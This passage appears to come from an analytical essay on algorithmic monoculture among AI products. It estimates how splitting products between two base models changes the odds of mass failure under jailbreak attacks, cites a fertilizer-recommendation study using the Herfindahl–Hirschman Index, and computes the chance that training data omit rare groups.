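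Splitting the ten products between two bases makes a mass failure less likely. Suppose products with the same base always fail together, and attacks on different bases succeed independently. Eight or more products then fail only if both attacks succeed, which happens 6.0% of the time, compared with 24.4% for a single base. If the two attacks' outcomes have a correlation of 0.40, the chance is 13.3%. That correlation is borrowed from the factual errors of different model families and could be quite different for jailbreaks.

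Using two bases also makes smaller failures more common. If the attacks are independent, there is a 42.8% chance that at least one base fails, and each failed base causes its five products to fail. With a single base, the chance that any product fails is 24.4%. The average number of failed products is the same in both cases, so whether companies should prefer two bases depends on how much worse it is for ten products to fail together than for five to fail on two separate occasions.

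Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, builds this trade-off into a model of farms that follow automated fertilizer advice. Each farm uses one prediction model, and errors that many farms share cause an extra loss. If all the models are equally accurate and their shared errors are independent, that loss grows with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman Index*, the sum of the squares of the models' market shares:

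HHI = Σ q_m².

The index measures concentration: it is 1 if every developer uses the same model family, and 0.5 if they split equally between two. For new derivatives on Hugging Face, Qwen's share of 69% and Meta's of 11% give an index of about 0.5, however the remaining families split the rest.

Belgaid calculated how much farms growing five cereal crops might gain from using a mixture of models. The mixtures could raise average prediction error by no more than 10%. They reduced the modelled loss by 11% to 42%, but that depends on the assumed cost and frequency of shared errors. When Belgaid assumed a correlation of 0.5 between different models' shared errors, the reduction was only 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 or above there was no material gain. Dividing farms equally among the three best models raised average prediction error by 23% to 99%, because the second- and third-best models were often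 much less accurate.

These are calculations, not measurements of losses on real farms, and the models are much simpler than language models. Still, companies that choose a base face a similar decision. A less popular base may be less accurate or less well tested. A company that chooses one accepts these drawbacks, but most of the benefit goes to others who would suffer from a mass failure. Each company may therefore choose the most popular base even when all of them would be better off with more variety.

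Adding bases also helps only if their weaknesses differ. Models that share training data may all misjudge a rare group that the data omit, as Cohen and colleagues point out. If the group makes up a share p of the population, a training set of N people omits it with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If a group makes up 0.1% of a population and a company collects 1,000 examples at random, the chance that the dataset misses the group is about 37%. If two companies each collect their own 1,000 examples, the chance that both datasets miss it is about 14%. The data behind two language models are rarely this separate, since developers draw on much of the same web text. If a company switches to another developer's base model to avoid a shared weakness, the new base may have it too.
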